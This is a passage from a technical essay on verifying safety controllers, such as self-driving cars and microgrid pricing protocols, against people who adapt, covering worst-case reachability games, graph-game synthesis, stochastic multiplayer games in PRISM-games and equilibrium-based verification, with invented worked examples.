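In words, speed times arrival time, minus the car's length, must be at least the stopping distance. No speed satisfies this when the runner arrives in 0.8 s. The unsafe stretch is shortest at 1.5 m/s, where it is still almost 4.3 m long. Accelerating at 3 m/s² after the reaction time would gain only about 14 cm before the runner arrived. Any car that passes must cross the unsafe stretch, so a controller that has to be safe against this pedestrian can never let the car pass.

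Now suppose the pedestrian enters at no more than 1 m/s. The arrival time is 2 s, and the condition holds at any speed from about 4.2 to 10.8 m/s.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Unsafe distances, pedestrian may run at 2.5 m/s | Unsafe distances, pedestrian enters at 1 m/s or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 2.4 m | −2.1 to 2.4 m | 1.5 to 2.4 m |
| 5 m/s | 5.0 m | −0.5 to 5.0 m | none |
| 10 m/s | 15.0 m | 3.5 to 15.0 m | none |
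| 12 m/s | 20.4 m | 5.1 to 20.4 m | 19.5 to 20.4 m |

A negative distance means the front of the car has crossed the pedestrian's path but the rear has not, so the pedestrian could walk into its side. This is why driving slowly isn't always safe. At 3 m/s, the car takes 1.5 s to move its own length.

Braking can also be the wrong response. If a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes for the walker from 12 m away, it is still rolling across their path when they reach the lane two seconds later. If it holds its speed, it is 3.5 m past them by then. A safety controller computed from the game would hold its speed, whereas a simple rule of braking for anyone who moves would cause a collision.

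### Adaptation within the limits and beyond them

The worst-case proof still holds under some of the adaptation that invalidated the fixed model. Pedestrians can step out in 60% of passes instead of 1%, or learn to wait until the car is close, because the proof covers every distance and doesn't depend on how often they step out.

The guarantee assumes a walking speed, a standing position and a reaction time. At 10 m/s, the car can clear the pedestrian's path in time from up to 15.5 m away and can stop in time from 15 m or more, so the two ranges overlap by only half a metre. The guarantee fails if the pedestrian enters at more than about 1.03 m/s, which is slower than most adults walk, or stands less than 1.95 m from the lane. People who trust the car may well stand closer than that, and nobody would consider it aggressive. A pedestrian who arrives early and waits 1 m from the lane also holds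 up the car indefinitely, because the car cannot safely pass somebody that close.

Another limit is that Tian and colleagues assume, as most work of this kind does, that the car always senses the state of both agents accurately. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until they are 1 m from the lane, the arrival time halves and the unsafe stretch returns, running from 5.5 m to 15 m. A reaction more than 0.05 s slower than specified also uses up the margin.

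Proving that a car is safe around each of two pedestrians separately doesn't prove that it is safe around both. Suppose the car is 14.9 m from one pedestrian's path and 19.9 m from another's, and either may step out at 1 m/s. The car should keep going if only the first steps out, and brake if only the second does. If both step out at once, braking stops the car 10 cm past the first path, while holding speed takes its front across the second just as that pedestrian arrives. If the car can only brake or hold its speed, one of them gets hit. Engineers who verified the car against each pedestrian separately have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the two won't move at once. To drop that assumption, they have to let a single adversary control both pedestrians, which makes the game larger.

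Worst-case verification therefore replaces an assumption about what people will do with one about what they can do. Some of these limits are physical, since nobody can run at 20 m/s. But the limit of 1 m/s is a behavioural assumption because almost any pedestrian could choose to go faster, and the guarantee from a proof that relies on it applies only if the pedestrian stays within that limit.

### Graph games and reactive synthesis

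Software also has discrete states, such as "waiting" or "giving way", for which distances and gradients are of little use. Computer scientists model such software using games on graphs, which *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) surveys. Each vertex is a state of the system and its surroundings, and belongs to either the controller or its environment. The owner of the current vertex chooses which edge to follow. The controller wins if the resulting path satisfies the specification, and a winning strategy is one that succeeds whatever the environment chooses.

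For a safety property, the computer starts by marking the collision states. It then marks any environment vertex with at least one edge into the marked set, and any controller vertex whose edges all lead into that set. It repeats this until there are no new vertices to mark. The marked vertices are the discrete counterpart of the backward reachable tube. From any unmarked controller vertex, the controller can choose an edge to another unmarked vertex, and always doing so is a winning strategy.

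Engineers can therefore compute a controller from the specification instead of designing one and then verifying it. This is reactive synthesis, a problem the logician Alonzo Church posed in the 1950s. If the starting state is marked, no controller can meet the specification under the stated assumptions. This result is the discrete version of finding that the car can never pass the runner.

In most games with a single objective, the controller can choose a good move from the current vertex alone, without memory. Combining objectives can make memory necessary. In an example from Randour, the controller must keep returning to two places, like a shuttle bus serving two stops. Without memory, it would take the same turn at the junction every time and never reach one of them. One bit recording the last stop is enough here, but other combinations need huge or even infinite memory, or random choices.

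Liveness properties also take more computation to verify than safety properties. A common way to express them is a parity game, in which each state has a number and the controller wins if the largest number that recurs forever is even. *Lasso Games* (2026) places parity games in the class NP ∩ coNP, which means that a computer can quickly check a short proof of who wins, though finding the winner may take much longer. In practice the number of states is often the bigger obstacle, since it multiplies with every car, pedestrian and traffic light that engineers add to the model.

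Randour also covers games in which the environment moves at random. If all its moves are random with known probabilities, the game is a Markov decision process, which corresponds to the fixed environment model E₀. A stochastic game has both random moves and an adversary, so engineers could use one to model sensor noise as chance while letting the pedestrian do anything.

### Hybrid games and control envelopes

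A car combines the two kinds of behaviour, since its software switches between modes while its position changes continuously. Differential game logic is a formal language for such hybrid games. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, use it with two players called Angel, who makes the controller's choices, and Demon, who makes the environment's. A game looks like a short program. In this notation, one way to write the passing car is

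( (a := 0 ∪ a := −b); w := ⊗; !(0 ≤ w ≤ 1); t := 0; {g′ = −v, v′ = a, y′ = −w, t′ = 1 & t ≤ τ ∧ v ≥ 0}ᵈ )ˣ

Angel first chooses between holding speed and braking. Demon then picks the pedestrian's speed w and loses immediately if w is outside the permitted range. The equations in braces describe how the car and the pedestrian move, where y is the pedestrian's distance from the lane. Demon decides how long this motion lasts, up to the reaction time τ, and how many rounds to play. If α is the game and φ means "no collision", the formula ⟨α⟩φ is true in exactly the states where Angel has a winning strategy.

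Kabra and colleagues compute a control envelope, a set of safe choices rather than a single strategy. Their method attaches to each point in the program a formula describing states from which Angel can still win. A choice is safe if it leads to a state satisfying the next formula. In their introductory example, Angel must keep a position x above zero. Each round, Angel either raises the speed v by an amount a any number of times, or lowers v by 1 and picks a new a. Demon then lets x change at speed v for as long as it likes. The method finds that Angel can win when x is positive and either v is at least zero or a is positive, because v is then already nonnegative or Angel can raise it until it is. Lowering the speed is safe only if v is at least 1.

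An envelope lets engineers change a car's driving style, for comfort or to save fuel, without a new proof. The formulas can also contain symbols instead of numbers, so one result covers every braking rate and reaction time. In one test problem, a car on a highway must follow another at a safe distance while the car in front may brake suddenly. The tool solved it in 91 seconds. The two earlier tools in the comparison could not solve it. CESAR handles systems without an adversary, and NYCS handles games but needs concrete numbers.

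However, NYCS solved all 25 problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target among obstacles, while the new tool solved only 17 and ran out of time on the rest. Kabra and colleagues chose examples with interesting control problems but fairly simple physics, because the computer algebra becomes a bottleneck.

### How large a game computers can solve

Hamilton-Jacobi solvers have traditionally stored V on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. The car and one pedestrian require three variables: the car's speed and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's position relative to the car. At 100 points per variable, the grid has a million points. Each additional pedestrian adds two variables and multiplies the number of points by 10,000, so three pedestrians require 100 trillion points.

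For systems with few variables, computation has become very fast. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, report that earlier work typically spent minutes to hours computing a tube and then used it unchanged. On one workstation graphics card, their solver recomputed a three-variable tube 112 times a second and a four-variable tube, on a fairly coarse grid of 31 points per variable, 61 times a second. A car could therefore drop the 1 m/s limit and have a new tube within a few hundredths of a second, but it would first have to detect that the limit no longer held.

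When there are more variables, researchers train neural networks to approximate V. These networks can overestimate or underestimate V, and an error in one direction labels an unsafe state as safe. Givens and colleagues train their network to err towards caution by a chosen margin. In a six-variable game in which one aircraft pursues another, it misclassified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach, an established method. Against a learned adversary, 7.8% of runs from starting positions the researchers had verified as safe still ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% with DeepReach and 16% with no safety controller.

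The extra margin also gives some protection against participants who exceed their assumed limits. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the model assumed, collision rates stayed steady until the change in speed roughly matched the margin, and then rose. The largest margin they tried was 0.10, or about 10%, which would cover a pedestrian who enters at 1.1 m/s instead of the assumed 1 m/s, but not one who runs.

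Feng and colleagues report good results in games with up to 80 variables. That figure overstates the advance for this purpose, because the 80-variable test is a network in which the controller sets the inputs of all but one component. In a problem closer to traffic, two cars approach a bottleneck from opposite ends and one must give way early. The cars got through in 99.7% of 100,000 simulated runs, but they were coordinating with each other rather than competing. In a test on a physical track with no people involved, a small remote-controlled car hit something three times in its first lap without the learned safety controller, then completed 10 laps with it and had no collisions.

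The certificates for these networks are statistical. Feng and colleagues certify sets of states in which at most 1% of cases lead to a violation, a hundred times the 0.01% failure rate of the car in the invented example. Givens and colleagues test 200,000 random points and bound the network's error on 99% of the space. These figures are reassuring if states occur at random, but a participant looking for the controller's mistakes may spend most of the time in the remaining 1%. The worst-case method assumes an adversary in order to cover this kind of search, so a sampled certificate gives up part of the method's guarantee.

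### The frozen robot problem

Robots in crowds face a problem similar to that of the car that can never pass the runner. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, in which "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a feasible path typically exists. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), one cause is that cautious predictions for each nearby person add up until they block every route.

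According to the same paper, even a robot that knows exactly where everyone is heading can freeze unless it also models how people cooperate with it. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a robot that doesn't expect this will wait for a gap that never opens. Trautman, Ma and colleagues studied cooperative navigation in 488 robot runs among dense crowds (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*), and Trautman concluded that modeling cooperation is critical for a robot to move through such crowds both safely and efficiently.

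The problem doesn't require a crowd either. In *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) cite experiments in which a robot's performance became three times worse between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although it didn't stop until the upper end of that range. They attribute this to robots misjudging how willing people are to share space, particularly by assuming that this willingness stays constant. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a doorway wide enough for both. A robot that predicts the pedestrian's path before planning its own expects no room and dodges. A robot that models the pedestrian's flexibility as changing during the encounter goes through alongside the pedestrian. This single worked example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

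Worst-case verification does not allow for cooperation, so controllers should be expected to freeze even when the calculation is correct. Human drivers routinely pass people standing 2 m from the lane because they accept a small risk, but a guarantee against every possible action rules out that risk.

Modelling people as cooperative allows the robot to move, but the guarantee then depends on their continuing to cooperate. As Soni and Fox described, they may learn to assert priority instead.

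### Narrowing the adversary with a learned model

A compromise is to keep the zero-sum game but remove actions that people are very unlikely to take. Tian and colleagues do this while the car is driving, allowing more actions again when someone's behaviour stops fitting the model. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, do it at design time by learning a small model of a driver and then synthesising a controller that wins against it.

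The driver is a simulation built in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture that represents perception, memory and decisions in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. It follows another car along a single lane and chooses its acceleration according to the time gap between them. A learning algorithm called L* gives the simulation sequences of inputs, here four levels of time gap, and records the responses. It builds a finite-state machine that reproduces those responses, tests the machine against the simulation on random sequences, and uses any mismatch to correct it. The final machine had 13 states and 52 transitions, small enough for the verification tool UPPAAL to solve the game.

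The resulting controller has three modes. It normally leaves the driver alone, gives a hint when the gap becomes risky, and brakes when the risk is high. It guarantees that the car won't hit the one in front before reaching its destination, as long as the driver behaves like the learned machine. The progress requirement is weaker, since it is met if at least one possible run reaches the destination.

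The learned machine gives exactly one response to each input in each state, so the driver has almost no freedom left to act as an adversary. The remaining uncontrolled behavior is mainly sensor error. Random tests may also have missed rare responses. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking the controller against the full simulation and refining the driver model whenever the check fails, but they did not apply this refinement in the case study, and no human drivers took part. They also suggest learning models that allow several responses to the same input, which would restore some of the variation between people.

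Even a perfect model of today's driver would not account for how the driver adapts to the controller, because the researchers learned the model before the controller existed. A driver who discovers that the car always brakes in time may start to follow more closely or look away, as the Autopilot drivers did once they knew how long they could ignore a reminder.

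## Checking what participants can gain by deviating

Engineers can account for what people stand to gain, which worst-case proofs and learned driver models leave out, by modelling participants as having goals and calculating whether they would do better by departing from the behaviour that a proof assumes. If they would, the assumption is unlikely to hold after deployment; otherwise, they at least have no selfish reason to deviate.

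### Games with chance and several players

In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues do this with stochastic multiplayer games, which are graph games with any number of players. Each state belongs to one player, who chooses an action there, and that action sets the probability of each possible next state. States can also carry rewards, which add up during play. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Once every player has a strategy, the game becomes a Markov chain, a random process in which nobody makes choices.

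The pedestrian in the invented example controls one state, with the actions "wait" and "step out". Rewards in these games can't be negative, so the engineer adds 1,000 to every outcome. Waiting then earns 1,000, while stepping out earns an average of 951 in front of human drivers and 1,000.9 in front of the verified car. An automated comparison of the two actions would have shown, before anyone deployed the car, that the 1% step-out rate in E₀ might not hold.

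### What a coalition can guarantee

Real models have too many states for anyone to compare actions by hand, so Chen and colleagues defined a logic, rPATL, for stating questions about them. Its central formula is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥q [ψ],

which is true if the players in coalition C have strategies that make ψ happen with probability at least q, whatever the other players do. (In this section C is a coalition, not a controller.) For example, ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ P≥0.999 [F≤120 through] means that the car can get through within 120 steps with probability at least 99.9%, however the pedestrians behave. A similar formula bounds the expected reward, and a third kind returns a number, the largest expected reward that the coalition can guarantee.

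In these games, either the coalition can guarantee the bound or the remaining players can prevent it. A designer can therefore use the same calculation to find what the car can guarantee and what a group of participants can block.

Engineers must choose whether the reward formulas count the reward of a run that never reaches its target as infinite, as zero, or as whatever it has accumulated. The choice affects how much a participant has to remember to earn the most. In one of the paper's examples, a player collects 1 unit per round and then either cashes in or plays on, with a 10% chance of losing everything by playing on. Playing on eight times and then cashing in earns 3.87 units on average. A player without memory has to cash in with the same probability every round, and can't average more than 2.78. An analysis that allowed only memoryless participants would therefore understate what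 they could gain.

### Solving the game

To evaluate a formula, the computer merges the coalition into one player and everybody else into an opponent. The result is a two-player zero-sum game like those of worst-case verification, except that some of the moves are random. It then solves the game by value iteration. For the probability of reaching a target, the target has value 1 and every other state starts at 0. Each round updates every other state s by the rule

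V(k+1, s) = best over actions a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(k, s′),

where "best" means the maximum if the coalition owns s and the minimum if the opponent does. For expected rewards, the computer also adds the reward of s.

A four-state example from Chen and colleagues illustrates the rule. Players 1 and 3 form a coalition that wants to reach the target. Player 1 moves first, and the better of its two actions leads to player 2's state or player 3's state with equal probability. Player 2 can stay in its state forever, while player 3 can move directly to the target. In the first round, the value of player 3's state rises to 1. In the second, the value of the first state rises to 0.5, and after that nothing changes. The coalition can therefore guarantee a 50% chance of reaching the target. If player 2 replaces player 3 in the coalition, the guaranteed chance falls to zero, because player 3 can refuse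 to move.

In games with loops, the values may keep changing by ever smaller amounts, so the software stops once no value changes by more than a set threshold. Šimaitis warns that this test doesn't guarantee a correct answer in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (2013), a doctoral thesis with the same title as the journal paper. The output is usually a good numerical estimate, but it isn't a certificate that somebody else could check.

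### The microgrid protocol

Chen and colleagues built these methods into PRISM-games, an extension of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, and used it to examine a protocol for sharing electricity. The protocol comes from *Influence of variable supply and load flexibility on Demand-Side Management* (Hildmann and Saffre, 2011), which extends a simple reactive pricing scheme that had already cut peak demand by over 25%.

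At each step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. If the household has a load to run, such as a washing machine, it checks the price. It starts the load if the price is below an agreed limit. If the price is above the limit, it starts the load only with an agreed probability, P_start, and otherwise backs off. Simulations had shown that peak demand and total cost fell significantly as long as every household followed these rules.

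The PRISM-games model, whose code is given in PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management*, covers two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each. A contacted household with nothing running receives a load with a probability that ranges from 27% in the early morning to 91% in the evening. The load lasts one to four steps. The price of starting it is the number of loads already running plus one, so it exceeds the limit of 1.5 whenever another load is running. For each step its load runs, a household earns 1 divided by the number of loads running in that step.

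The researchers first made every household obey and searched for the P_start that gave the best average result.

| Households | Best P_start if all obey | States in the model | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 | 8,328 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 | 82,560 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 | 473,088 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 | 2,145,120 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 | 7,260,756 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 |

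With two households, the best rule is never to back off, so there is no instruction to back off that a household could disobey. With six, a household that follows the rule backs off 40% of the time when another load is running.

The researchers then let households ignore the limit and calculated what coalitions of each size could guarantee their members. Individuals and small coalitions could guarantee a better value per household than any larger group. Over the three days, a household acting alone could guarantee itself 11.79 units in a microgrid of four and 8.46 in a microgrid of six, even if all the others used the same freedom against it.

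A small calculation shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the manager contacts a household that has a two-step load, while one other load has two steps left to run. If the household starts its load and nobody else joins in, it earns half a unit per step, or 1 in total. Its neighbour's earnings fall from 2 to 1, but the household doesn't bear that loss. If the household backs off, it earns nothing until the manager contacts it again, and in a group of six the chance of that is one in six at each step. The code doesn't save the load for later, so the household also has to wait for a new one.

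### Why simulation missed it

When all the households obey the limit, the model is a Markov chain, as Šimaitis points out. A household that ignores the limit has probability zero in that chain, so a million simulated days would contain no examples of it, and an exact proof about the chain would not cover it either. In the notation used for controllers, the simulations tested the pricing rule together with E₀, a fixed environment model in which households obey. The game leaves part of the environment unspecified, and solving the game shows which way self-interest would move that part. Engineers can therefore learn something about the response map R without any data on how households respond.

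Let σ* be the strategies that the protocol prescribes, and let V be the coalition's expected reward. What coalition C gains by deviating while everybody else obeys is

gain(C) = max over σ of V(σ, σ* for the others) − V(σ* for everyone).

If the gain is zero, no deviation pays. An rPATL formula instead returns what the coalition can guarantee itself even if the others do their worst to it. The others could also obey, so this guarantee can't exceed the first term of the gain, which is the most the coalition can earn while they do. If the guarantee exceeds what the coalition earns by obeying, then deviating pays. If it doesn't, deviating might still pay when the others follow the rules. To show that no deviation pays, engineers have to fix the others' strategies and let only the coalition choose.

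### The penalty rule

Chen and colleagues proposed a simple penalty that lets the manager cancel one load in each step when the cost is above the limit. In the microgrid of six households, this reduced the value that a household deviating alone could guarantee itself by 29%, from 8.46 to 6.02. The value per household was now highest when all of them cooperated, and small coalitions could no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating.

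Those two figures come from different kinds of model. According to PRISM's notes on the files, every household can deviate in the version without the penalty, but in the version with the penalty, households outside the coalition obey. A household does at least as well with obedient neighbours as with hostile ones, so the comparison, if anything, understates the penalty's effect.

The penalty model may overstate how well the penalty deters deviation. The manager is a player outside the coalition, so the formula treats it as an opponent that cancels whichever load hurts the coalition most. If the manager cancelled loads at random, a deviating household would end up with at least 6.02 units, perhaps enough to make deviating worthwhile again. The published code also lets the manager cancel any running load, even one that started when nothing else was running. A real microgrid would need a rule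 for choosing whose load to cancel, and engineers would have to add that rule to the model and check the incentives again.

The same kind of calculation applies to the pedestrian, who gains an expected 0.9 units by stepping out in front of the verified car. A fine worth 10 units would remove the incentive only if the police imposed it in more than 9% of such cases.

### When the payoffs are wrong

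The gain from deviating depends on what participants value, which engineers often have to guess. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much the pedestrian values avoiding a collision. If that value were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the gain from stepping out in front of the verified car would be exactly zero, and at any higher value waiting would be better.

Checking coalitions is harder because it also requires choosing how to combine their members' rewards. Suppose a car fails to yield 0.3% of the time when a pedestrian steps out. A lone pedestrian who steps out loses 2 units on average and should wait. But if five people want to cross and the first to step out takes all the risk, the other four gain 1 unit each, and the group is 2 units better off. A check that adds up the group's rewards would therefore find a profitable deviation, even though a check of individuals would not.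 The deviation happens only if somebody is willing to go first at a loss, which the group's total doesn't show.

The microgrid study has a problem of this kind. In the journal paper, a coalition's reward is the sum of its members' values. The code on PRISM's site, which produced the published graphs according to the site's notes, counts 1 divided by the number of loads only once per step, however many members are running loads. If two members have the only two loads, the sum gives them half a unit each, while the code gives them a quarter each. Rataj's *Translation of Probabilistic Games* includes another version of the same model, which adds up the members' values as the journal paper does.

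The code's rule makes larger coalitions look worse than they are, including the fully obedient group used as the benchmark, so the graphs probably exaggerate the advantage of deviating alone. The incentive to deviate doesn't depend on the rule, because a household acting alone gets the same reward under either rule, and the two-step calculation uses only that reward. The rule also can't explain why full cooperation came out best under the penalty, because it biases the results most against the largest coalition.

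### Deviations that the model leaves out

A result of "no profitable deviation" covers only the deviations that the modeller thought of. The households in this model can deviate only by starting a load when the price is too high. They can't split one load into several small ones, or register twice so that the manager contacts them more often. The Maine paper mill that inflated its baseline would have appeared to comply in a model that began after the baseline was measured.

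Collusion is easier to include, but the search can be slow. Chen and colleagues extended rPATL so that engineers can assign each player a cost and search for any coalition within a total cost limit that could achieve a given result. If every household has a cost of 1, a limit of 3 covers every group of up to three. The problem is NP-hard, and the number of possible groups grows so fast that no known method solves it quickly in all cases. The search also covers only the players in the model. An app company that controlled the washing machines in half the homes would be a single player with many loads. A model with one player per household would include it only if the engineers searched for coalitions of that size.

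Players in these games also know more than people do. Their strategies can use the full state of the model, such as how many steps each neighbour's load has left, while real households see only a price. People may be unable to carry out some of the deviations that the software finds, though an app that collects data from thousands of them perhaps could. If the software finds that no player can gain by deviating, the extra knowledge strengthens that finding, because a household that knows less can't do better.

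The method doesn't predict how soon anyone will discover a profitable deviation, or whether they will bother. PRISM-games can construct the strategy that achieves the best value, so engineers at least know what to look for in the data after deployment. But the model keeps the players' goals fixed for three simulated days. If a household gradually stops caring about a small saving, or a neighbourhood turns against the manager after a few unfair cancellations, the payoffs have changed and engineers would need a new model.

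### Larger games and simultaneous moves

The seven-household model was the largest that Chen and colleagues could analyse. Checking one property took about 18 minutes. Šimaitis reported that storing the game took about 20 gigabytes, and he considered memory more of a bottleneck than time. Each added household multiplied the number of states by 2.6 to 6.3, so a computer with more memory could handle a few more households, but not a town. Engineers who apply the result to a town have to assume that the pattern from two to seven households continues.

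Checking only whether one coalition gains by deviating from a protocol that everyone else follows can take less effort than solving the full game. With the others' strategies fixed, only the coalition has choices, so the game reduces to a Markov decision process, which more tools can solve. One such tool is Storm, an open-source model checker known for its speed. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) is a tutorial on using it for such models. In the penalty version of the microgrid, this shortcut would require a fixed rule for the manager's cancellations, which a real deployment needs anyway.

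Players in the microgrid model take turns, which suits a manager that contacts one household at a time, but road users often move simultaneously. Parker, one of the developers of PRISM-games, began a 2024 talk on verification with stochastic games with systems in which several agents act concurrently, often with opposing goals. PRISM-games now handles concurrent games, in which players choose without seeing one another's current move. PRISM's documentation gives the example of two users of a wireless channel, each with a limited supply of energy, whose transmissions may fail if they transmit at the same time.

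A guarantee can depend on whether participants move in turn or at the same time. Suppose a car and an oncoming cyclist each swerve to one of two sides, and collide if they choose the same one. In a turn-based game where a hostile cyclist moves second, a collision is certain. In a concurrent game, the car can choose its side at random and avoid the cyclist half the time. The software finds such strategies by solving a small table of simultaneous choices at every state, which takes longer than picking the best action from a list. The better guarantee holds only if the cyclist can't see which way the car is turning before choosing a side.

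PRISM's *Case Studies* lists turn-based games for autonomous urban driving, for robots that move among people, and for planning drone missions with a human operator. The drone example shows why it matters what engineers model as chance and what they model as choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tired operator misses a target in 6% of images and sometimes asks the drone for a second pass, which has the same independent chance of a miss. The misses are chance, and if engineers also treat requests for a second pass as chance, at an observed rate of 30%, they will calculate that the team finds 95.7% of targets. If they treat those requests as the operator's choice, they can guarantee only 94%, because an operator who has come to trust the drone may stop asking.

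## Assuming that participants play an equilibrium

If participants gain by abandoning the behaviour that a proof relies on, engineers still need to know what they will do instead. Rational verification assumes that participants will settle into an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which none of them gains by changing strategy alone. The proof then has to cover only equilibrium behaviour, which excludes most of what an adversary could do but can include habits that nobody had before the controller was introduced.

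### Some equilibria or all of them

*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) motivates this assumption with a self-driving car. If the car had to be safe even when every other driver was conspiring to kill its passenger, the best strategy would be to keep it locked in a garage. Real drivers have their own destinations to reach, so rational verification gives each participant a goal. It requires the property being verified to hold only in executions where the participants act in line with those goals (*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games*, 2023).

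Let σ be a list of strategies, one per player, and let payᵢ(σ) be what player i receives when everyone follows it. The list is a Nash equilibrium if

payᵢ(σ) ≥ payᵢ(σ with σᵢ′ in place of σᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and a property may hold in only some of them. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification*, study whether it holds in at least one. EVE, the tool that *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents, can also check whether it holds in all of them. Engineers who want to certify safety need the second answer, because a single collision-free equilibrium shows only that people could settle into safe habits. The first question is more useful for finding trouble. If some equilibrium contains a collision, engineers know which habits to worry about.

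In Brice's version the controller's strategy is fixed, and only the participants have to be in equilibrium with one another. Write Eq(C) for the set of equilibria among participants when the controller is C. The claim becomes

for every E in Eq(C), C ∥ E ⊨ P.

Engineers work out Eq(C) from people's goals, so it serves as a theory of the response map R.

### An empty threat

The verdict also depends on what counts as an equilibrium. In an example with invented payoffs, a car chooses whether to go or yield, and a pedestrian sees the choice and then steps out or waits.

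| Car | Pedestrian | Car's payoff | Pedestrian's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits | 1 | 0 |
| Goes | Steps out | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Yields | Steps out | 0 | 1 |
| Yields | Waits | 0 | 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the car goes and the pedestrian waits. In another, the pedestrian plans to step out whatever the car does, so the car yields. This is also an equilibrium because the car would cause a collision by going, and the pedestrian already has the best possible payoff. The pedestrian loses nothing by threatening to walk in front of a moving car, because the car yields and the threat never has to be carried out.

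A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such bluffs by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even those it never does. If the car did go, the pedestrian would rather wait, so the second equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect. Brice illustrates the same problem with two people who will each earn money if both sign a document. Both refusing to sign is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by signing alone, but not a subgame-perfect one.

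| Property | Every Nash equilibrium | Every subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | holds | holds |
| The car gets through without stopping | fails | holds |

The order of moves also matters. If the pedestrian chooses first and the car responds, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that the pedestrian steps out and the car yields, so the second property fails again.

The first property holds in every case, but this is weak evidence of safety. Both players lose 1,000 in a collision and can always avoid one, so assuming that they play an equilibrium already rules out collisions. On a real street, people collide because they misjudge speeds or don't look, and the model leaves out such mistakes.

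Another way to deal with several equilibria is to select one. *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties* (Santos, 2020) adds queries to PRISM-games, the tool from the microgrid study, that search for an equilibrium with the largest total payoff. Santos argues that strict competition is often too strong an assumption, because agents may do better by collaborating. That is a good reason not to model people as adversaries, but people may not settle into the equilibrium with the largest total, which is the one a designer would hope for. In the crossing game, the rule doesn't select a single equilibrium, because the total is 1 whether the car or the pedestrian goes first.

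### How hard the check is

When each player either meets its goal or misses it, Gutierrez and colleagues search for an equilibrium in two steps. The computer first finds, for each player, the "punishing" states, from which all the other players together can keep that player from its goal. It then looks for a path that satisfies the property and where any player who misses its goal would enter a punishing state by deviating. These equilibria can therefore depend on threats, such as everyone else at a crossing acting together to block one person, even though this harms them too.

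The difficulty of verification depends on the language used to state goals and properties. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express statements such as "the car waits until the crossing is clear". A simpler fragment called GR(1) covers statements of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening too". With mean-payoff goals, players maximise their long-run average reward per step.

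| Participants' goals | Property | Difficulty of finding an equilibrium with the property |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of players |
| Mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

In the first row, the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the input. Going from n = 5 to n = 6 takes that number from about 4 billion to about 4 billion squared. PSPACE means the memory required grows only polynomially, as in ordinary LTL model checking, so simpler goals remove most of the extra difficulty. But if players can't observe the whole state, as pedestrians and drivers can't, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

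Brice finds that checking a fixed controller is coNP-complete when goals are parity conditions or mean payoffs, for both Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly but may take a long time to find one. The problem becomes undecidable in energy games, where each participant has a resource, such as the charge in a household battery, that must never fall below zero. When participants value later rewards less than earlier ones, as impatient pedestrians do, the problem is at least as hard as a question that has been open for years.

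### When no equilibrium exists

If a game has no equilibria, any property holds vacuously in all of them. Brice calls this the "temptation of chaos". In his example of a mean-payoff game, the controller always receives 0, but the participants have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the claim that the controller receives more than 1 counts as verified under the usual definition.

He lets each participant fall short of its best payoff by up to ε, finds the smallest ε for which an equilibrium exists, and checks the property at that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1, and the false certificate disappears. The check becomes somewhat harder, requiring a polynomial-time algorithm that can repeatedly call a solver for NP problems.

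A controller with unlimited memory can create a game that has no equilibrium. Suppose it rewards a participant more for waiting longer to act, but gives nothing for waiting forever. The participant then has no best time to act, so no equilibrium exists. A program that searches for a controller with a valid certificate might therefore choose one that leaves people without any stable way to respond. Restricting the controller to finite memory prevents this in games where players discount later rewards. For mean-payoff games with many participants, Brice leaves open whether an algorithm can always decide if a suitable controller exists.

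### Software as a commitment

A car maker fixes the software before a pedestrian meets the car, and the pedestrian can learn how it behaves. A Stackelberg game has the same structure. One player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, observes it and chooses a best response. If J_L and J_F are the costs to leader and follower, the leader solves

minimise J_L(u_L, u_F*) over u_L, where u_F* minimises J_F(u_L, u_F).

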